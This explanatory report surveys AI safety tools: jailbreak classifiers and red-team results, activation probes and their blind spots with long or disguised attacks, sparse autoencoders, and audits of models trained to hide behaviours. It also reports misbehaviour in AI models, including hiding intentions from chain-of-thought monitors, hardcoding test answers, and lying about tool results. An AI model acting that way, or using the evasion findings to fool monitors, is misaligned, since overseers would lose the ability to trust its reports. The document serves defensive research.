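Training doesn't remove every failure, so developers also use tools that look for dangerous requests and hidden faults. Some read text, and others read the numbers a model computes as it runs. The best-documented tool has kept its false alarms low in real traffic. The share of problems these tools catch is less certain, and in tests it has sometimes collapsed when the inputs changed.

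### What each tool reads

A text classifier is usually a language model that developers have trained further to score how harmful a piece of text is. It can screen requests to any model and the model's replies, but this means running a second model on every word.

A probe reads activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer of a model produces for every token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

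score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Developers train a probe's weights on labelled examples. The probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

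Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It converts the activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training typically minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where x is the original, x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the pressure to use few features at once. A language model then reads the passages that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "criticism of governments". Researchers hoped that these features would show which concepts a model was using, including ones nobody had thought to look for.

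### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on the great majority of questions in a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's defence against universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They used these examples to train one classifier for requests and another for replies. The reply classifier scores each reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

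To test a first prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and invited 405 people to look for one. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

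In one report that had seemed to succeed, the classifier flagged the harmful text, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the fault.

Anthropic then built new classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the model with classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that differed from those used in training, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

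The paper's abstract gives the 3,000 hours, the 0.38 points and the 23.7% within a few sentences of each other, but they are not all results for the same system. The red team spent the 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38 points were measured on a version that covered only chemical weapons and that the red team never attacked. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

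In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the system, and a participant found a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's own later tests of a system of the same design, red teams found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These jailbreaks took 27 hours each on average.

### The 2026 version

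Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with its request. This improved protection but used 50% more compute. They then added a first-stage classifier that needed less compute, and ran the exchange classifier only on the exchanges it flagged.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their scores:

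final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

A probe and a text classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to misjudge different cases. Two text classifiers made more similar errors, so pairing them helped less.

The probe also needed a different kind of training, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score a reply as it appears. A harmful reply and a harmless one may begin with the same innocuous sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for that sentence towards 50%. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm.

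Only the refusal figures in the table measure behaviour on production traffic; the protection figures come from tests. The last four compute figures, from Cunningham and colleagues, are relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not to the guarded model's compute.

| System | Protection in tests | Refusals in production traffic | Added compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | About 44% | More than the January 2025 version |
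| January 2025 version | Over 95% of attempts blocked | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% of the guarded model's cost |
| Previous generation, as retested | 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| 2026 production version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious failure is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. The final system had the lowest rate of serious failures, but the counts are very small. If its true rate were the same as the two-stage version's, a test of 198,000 attempts would still produce one failure or none about 48% of the time, and at the previous generation's rate it would do so about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared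 with the previous generation's 13 in 695,000, which is better evidence of progress.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Paid testing of the two-stage version had also found none, but experts outside that programme later found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. Getting past the filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of a kind that had worked on the previous generation reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

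The refusal figures are much more reliable. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on a month of production traffic in December 2025, which usually means that the system scored real conversations without blocking any. The researchers compare it with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which would be a fall of 87%, but the earlier figure came from a small sample and a system with a different constitution. When they retested the previous-generation system, it refused 0.073%, so the fall to 0.05% is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

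Two of the systems had better refusal rates in production than in testing. Anthropic set the thresholds of the previous-generation system and the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In production they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively.

Because a refusal rate counts both correct and mistaken refusals, the final system's false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Its precision and its recall on real attacks are unknown.

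The saving in compute is large under any interpretation. If the previous generation used about as much compute as the January 2025 version, the final system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Such requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble the everyday questions of people who defend computer systems. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a short request was surrounded by large amounts of ordinary code.

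The standard probes missed almost all long attacks. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of them, compared with 13.7% of short attacks.

An example shows why. Suppose a probe scores harmful tokens +8 and harmless tokens −1, and flags any prompt with an average above zero. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages +3.5. Adding 900,000 harmless tokens of code lowers the average to about −1, so the probe no longer flags the prompt. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but this may not be enough. Even if each harmful token counted a thousand times as much as a harmless one, the average would still be about −0.1.

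One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of the average. A single harmful passage then stands out however long the prompt is, but one harmless token with a mistakenly high score can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of such a score, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. In the researchers' tests, one probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

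They selected a compromise design that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Probe using highest scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
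| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, slightly better than the new design did, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search, found another design that generalised from short prompts and missed 4.8% of long attacks.

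None of this solved the problem in the last column, which shows a test where another Gemini model rewrote attacks to look like a natural part of an innocent prompt. The selected probe missed more than two in five of these attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

This weakness hardly shows in the selected probe's overall test error of 2.64%, because the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They chose this weighting because real attacks are rare and users dislike wrongful refusals, which is sensible when setting a threshold for a product. But the 2.64% is not the share of attacks the probe missed, which was well over 3%.

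Combining tools helped here, as it had at Anthropic. When the probe handled clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a combination of the two can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped, so the evidence is stronger for the cost saving than for the gain in accuracy.

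The findings informed the probes that Google then deployed in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't give these probes' miss rate or false-alarm rate, and the deployed design may differ from the one they selected for the paper. The published figures are therefore announced performance, though some of the false alarms were measured on recorded user traffic.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

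Sparse autoencoders had attracted far more excitement than probes. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most studies had judged the autoencoders by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstructed the activations. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the features are useful for practical tasks.

In some studies, researchers had successfully used features to remove a bias from a classifier, find faults in a model of human preferences and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. But Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that each of these studies examined a single example, and that some compared the method with weak alternatives.

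Kantamneni and colleagues tested features as the input to probes. The features sometimes outperformed ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. The features also seemed good at exposing faulty data, but simpler tools gave similar results.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a task they thought would favour them, detecting harmful requests in prompts that used unfamiliar jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do this, and so should work better on jailbreaks it wasn't trained on.

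Instead, the ordinary probe did better, and was almost perfect even on the new prompts. A probe with one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it read the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the original ones, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

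Smith and colleagues did find one use for the features, which quickly revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They corrected these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe. They thought they could probably have found them another way, given more time. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

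Smith and colleagues' praise for linear probes also depended on the test, because the probes' success on unfamiliar jailbreaks did not carry over to very long prompts. Their new prompts did not run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and they usually took the highest score in a prompt. In the later Gemini study, a linear probe that used the highest running average caught 98% of long attacks but also flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts.

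*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on two tasks, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The tasks were detecting a concept in text and steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include the concept. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an unreadable answer got zero even if it was full of the concept.

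For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average with it, and use the difference as a probe. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

The comparison somewhat favoured the simpler methods that learn from examples. They had up to 144 labelled examples per concept, while the autoencoders relied on features that a language model had labelled automatically. A wrong label would make a useful feature look useless. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that something like this happened. When they used labelled data to choose and name the features, sparse autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

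That corrects the earlier result, and Jørgensen and Hansen call it a partial rebuttal. But a method that needs labelled examples of a concept can no longer find concepts nobody has thought of, which was much of the original appeal. In Wu and colleagues' ranking, even fine-tuning came below a plain prompt.

### Tools in the hands of an investigator

Detection scores may be the wrong test for a tool meant to help an investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured the usefulness of such tools more directly. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour.

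An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write users' messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
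| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Other tools that read or changed activations helped the agent with some models but made it less successful with others.

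Sheshadri and colleagues had developed the tools using quicker tests that did not involve the agent. In one, a language model guessed the behaviour from a tool's output. In another, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether the output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

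Agents often didn't use a good tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-completion tool, they never called it. The basic versions of the three best tools scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than ordinary chat. Scores improved when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

Tools also led agents away from searches that would have worked. An agent that read the Petri summaries questioned the model roughly one-third as often as an agent without them. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up on those reports.

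Finally, an agent could have the evidence and still not reach the right conclusion. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. A judge who already knows the behaviour can easily see that the clue is relevant, so a test with such a judge overstates how much the clue would help someone who doesn't know the behaviour.

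The sparse autoencoder did help in one case, where a model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without the tool and 8 of 16 with it. The tool had shown features for regulation and criticism of government, and the agent asked about those subjects until the bias appeared. The researchers picked this example from hundreds of combinations of model and tool, so luck may have made the difference look larger. With each of three other tools, the agent found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

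How the researchers had hidden the behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group better resembles a future model with an unintended fault. Researchers deliberately added a behaviour to all 56 models, and such narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same clues.

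## What do safety techniques cost when they run on everything?

The alignment tax, meaning the burden a safety technique imposes, has four parts: lost capability, added compute, delay, and the time people spend on alerts and wrongful refusals. They need separate measurements because a technique can have almost no effect on one and a ruinous effect on another.

The costs of a safety technique are easy to overlook in a demonstration. Suppose a conversation costs one cent to run and a monitor adds 25%. Monitoring 1,000 conversations for a paper adds $2.50. A service with a billion conversations a day would pay an extra $2.5 million a day, or about $900 million a year. At that price, a company may monitor only a sample of its traffic, and the recall reported in the paper then applies only to that sample. Cunningham and colleagues write that a compute overhead of about 23%, together with the refusal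 rate, made Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers less practical to deploy.

### Screening in two stages

A company can save most of the compute by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags:

cost = cheap check + share escalated × expensive check

If a first check uses 1% of the main model's compute and escalates 5% of traffic to a second check that uses 25%, the two together use 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%. That would cost the service above $225,000 a day. If 20% of traffic were escalated, the total would be 6%. Running the second check on all traffic would use less compute than running both only if the first check escalated more than 96%.

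Running a second, more compute-intensive check only on what the first check flags saves compute but lowers recall somewhat, because attacks the first check misses never reach the second. If the first check catches 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. Developers therefore set the first check to flag more readily, which increases the share escalated to the second.

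One of Anthropic's real systems fits the formula. Its first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it, so the first should account for 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues report the same figure. Escalating less traffic would have saved little, but a first check that used less compute could save a lot, and they later replaced the first classifier with a probe.

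### Alerts and wrongful refusals

If people review the alerts, their time follows from the alert rate:

reviewer hours = conversations × alert rate × minutes per alert ÷ 60

Anthropic's 2026 production classifiers flag 0.05% of traffic. At that rate, a billion conversations a day would produce 500,000 alerts. Assuming each alert takes five minutes to review, the work would take about 41,700 hours a day, or about 5,200 people working eight-hour shifts. At $30 an hour, the reviewers would cost $1.25 million a day, more than five times the cost of compute for the two-stage screen.

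A company can avoid this by blocking flagged conversations automatically, but mistaken blocks then take up users' time. If nearly all the flagged conversations are harmless and each refusal wastes two minutes, users lose about 16,700 hours a day. The company doesn't pay for those hours, so it may give them too little weight.

Some safety techniques save human time. Auto-review, for example, reduced 720 approval requests to three interruptions in OpenAI's snapshot.

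### Delay

Checks slow an agent down when they must finish before it can act. An agent that takes 200 actions and waits two seconds for approval of each loses nearly seven minutes. If only 7% of its actions need approval, as in the same snapshot, it loses about half a minute.

Safety work can also delay a whole model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported such a delay on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed pre-training by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect its model weights from theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

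Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This wait will recur with every new model, unlike the one-time delay of six weeks. Neither figure measures the delay caused by a single technique, because the company is changing its security, monitoring and training together.

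*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the laboratory takes extra safety compute from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it takes that compute from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays better services. In the model, taking compute only from customers is best when they gain enough from finishing the frontier work. Otherwise, it is better to cut capability research as well.

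In Gan's main calibration, moving customers' compute to safety work early cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. The best rule tested that also cut capability research improved on this by less than one percentage point. Gan assumed both starting risks, so the results are more useful for comparing sources of compute than for forecasting catastrophe.

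### Lost capability

The early evidence on lost capability comes from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that this training made the model worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced the losses by mixing in training on ordinary pre-training text. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the tests but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. Keeping the model closer to its starting point worked less well.

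The compute cost was small. The final RLHF run used 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 that OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3.

The loss to customers was probably smaller than the public tests indicated. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models. On customers' prompts, raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique that makes models much less capable, because people would have a reason to choose more capable models without it.

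Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, had larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples. They compared two sets of examples, SafeChain, which contained long reasoning, and DirectRefusal, which paired each harmful question with a short stock thought and a refusal. The table shows average accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

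| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, so a developer who counted only compute would have seen almost no downside.

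The size of the loss varied between models. After SafeChain training, a model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning lost only one percentage point on difficult science questions, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model lost eight points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own reasoning.

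Several newer methods fit that idea. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates its own safety examples after researchers steer it towards refusing. The paper reports favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning on two families of open models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that a program can check, and aims to improve safety with no loss of general capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an approach from earlier work that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. An older review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that such remedies reduce the loss but leave a slight one.

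A slight loss is hard to distinguish from none, as Chen and colleagues found when they checked their automated researchers' methods. *SAVeR$^2$* defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or as zero if performance stays the same or rises. A small test could therefore easily show no tax when there is one.

Huang and colleagues also call their procedure a simplified version of production training. They added safety training after reasoning training, in a separate step with no reasoning examples. DeepSeek designed the final stage of R1's training to improve harmlessness and reasoning together, which may avoid some of the loss in reasoning.

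### Paying for readable reasoning

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. Rewarding a model for satisfying a chain-of-thought monitor can improve its behaviour at first, but too much of this training teaches it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. The developer may therefore have to forgo some of the improvement.

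Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also mean giving up some capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The Forum adds that other considerations may override this advice.

A developer could also use more compute to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, by choosing a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a large model needs 1,000 tokens for a task at 10 units of compute each, and a smaller one reaches the same accuracy with 4,000 tokens at 4 units each. The smaller model uses 16,000 units instead of 10,000, which is 60% more.

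That overhead is far more than the 2.25% for the two-stage screen because it applies to the main model's work. A company might accept it for a few dangerous tasks but not for all its traffic. If those tasks made up 5% of the compute, the overall cost would rise by 3%, provided the company could identify the tasks in advance.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's capability and how easily its reasoning can be monitored, in tests on small open models. On mathematics, better performance went with more monitorable reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but less monitorable reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter one. Training the smaller model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but much worse at its tasks.

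*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models directly for monitorability. Its method restored much of the monitorability that earlier training had damaged, and helped monitors predict the behaviour of models without that damage on three safety benchmarks. If the gains last, the extra work could happen mostly once, during training, instead of on every answer. But the Forum advises against training chains of thought to "look nice", and a developer would need to check that the new training doesn't teach concealment.

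### When the need for oversight grows faster

The calculations above assume that the amount of work to check stays the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider what happens as AI systems do more of the research that produces new AI systems. They define the oversight gap as

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight capacity, which includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools, limits how much a company can achieve. A company may also leave capacity unused to save money or time.

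Automating research can increase the need for oversight. AI researchers work faster than human researchers and produce more code and experiments to review. They may also make more errors, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. At the same time, a company's capacity for oversight may shrink if it employs fewer human researchers, or if those who remain lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work themselves.

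Review capacity can also grow. Automation may free researchers to review more, and AI systems leave extensive records and can help check them. But review capacity has to grow as fast as the output, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled.

Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time in September 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. If each hour of an agent's work needed one minute of human review, about 500 people would have to be reviewing at all times.

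Chan and colleagues suggest that companies measure the gap directly by taking random samples of AI-produced work, recording how people reviewed it and counting the defects found later. They also propose tracking how researchers divide their time. Both measures could come too late, because they describe automation that has already happened.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders have had to estimate how many people work on safety. The research firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. xAI didn't respond, and the other three companies said the estimates were too low but didn't supply their own figures.

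Glass.ai estimated that Anthropic had 119 safety staff. In November 2026 Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. Either its safety staff roughly doubled or Glass.ai had missed many people, or both. The new projects also include computer security, which Anthropic may not have counted as safety work before.

In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new Superalignment team. It dissolved the team within a year. The 20% is an announced figure, and outsiders need a measured share to compare it with.

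Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reported how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News reported that 6–12% of the company's computing resources went to safety monitoring, but that range probably combines two figures, since EconoTimes gives 12% as the share for research driven by AI.

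The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week. It covers only research and development, so it excludes the compute that the company's safeguards use on customers' traffic.

Chan and colleagues believe that companies already track their compute closely, so more detailed reports should be feasible. Because such figures could reveal a company's strategy to competitors, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments or totals for the whole industry. Their proposed breakdown separates training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and public use. It has no category for monitoring, so even a company that published every figure could leave out how much compute its safeguards use.

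## Can performance after release be forecast before it?

Almost every delivered figure so far was measured after release, when users had already encountered the problem. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation for estimating some of these figures before release. The developer replays real conversations using the new model, measures how often it misbehaves, and later compares the result with how often it misbehaves in use.

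### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
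4. Fix the list of behaviours to count and the instructions for the graders, which are models that check each reply for one behaviour. The share of replies with a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

A random sample represents ordinary use, unlike the "challenging prompts" in OpenAI's usual tests, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave.

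The forecast covers the whole model, including all its training. Williams and colleagues did not compare versions trained with and without a particular technique, so their results don't show what any one technique contributes.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

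### The GPT-5.4 test

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for the reasoning version of GPT-5.4. Eleven were failures such as hateful content or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine were kinds of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed each rate would be unchanged from the previous model, GPT-5.2. The other used the challenging prompts, which covered nine of the 20 behaviours.

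The simulation's most favourable result was on whether a rate would rise or fall. Among the behaviours that the challenging prompts covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts for 7. These figures pool three releases, two of which the researchers studied only in retrospect. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right on 4 out of 4 and the challenging prompts on 2.

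Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so they could not show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation was right in 8 and the challenging prompts in 9.

A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the reliability of forecasts of large changes also matters. Based on the published rates, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those 12.

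Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
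| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. The problem became three times as common as it was in GPT-5.2, while a developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected it almost to disappear.

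OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the published rates show that assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given about the same median error, 1.5. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, but most of that comes from the large differences between behaviours. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with real rates works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

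### Did the simulation beat assuming no change?

The researchers had registered a formal test of this question. For each behaviour they calculated

loss = −[r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and r is the real one. The loss is smallest when the forecast is exactly right. They averaged the difference in loss between the two methods over the 20 behaviours, then checked how often randomly swapping the methods' results would favour the simulation at least as much. The answer was 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that the simulation was better.

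This measure gives much more weight to common behaviours, and three of them largely determined the result. Fabricated facts added 10.0 ten-thousandths to the simulation's loss compared with assuming no change, and calculator hacking added 5.7, while lying about tools reduced it by 9.7. The other 17 behaviours together added 0.5.

The simulation did better on large changes, where forecasts are most needed. It was closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A no-change forecast cannot predict a new problem, even if it is accurate on average.

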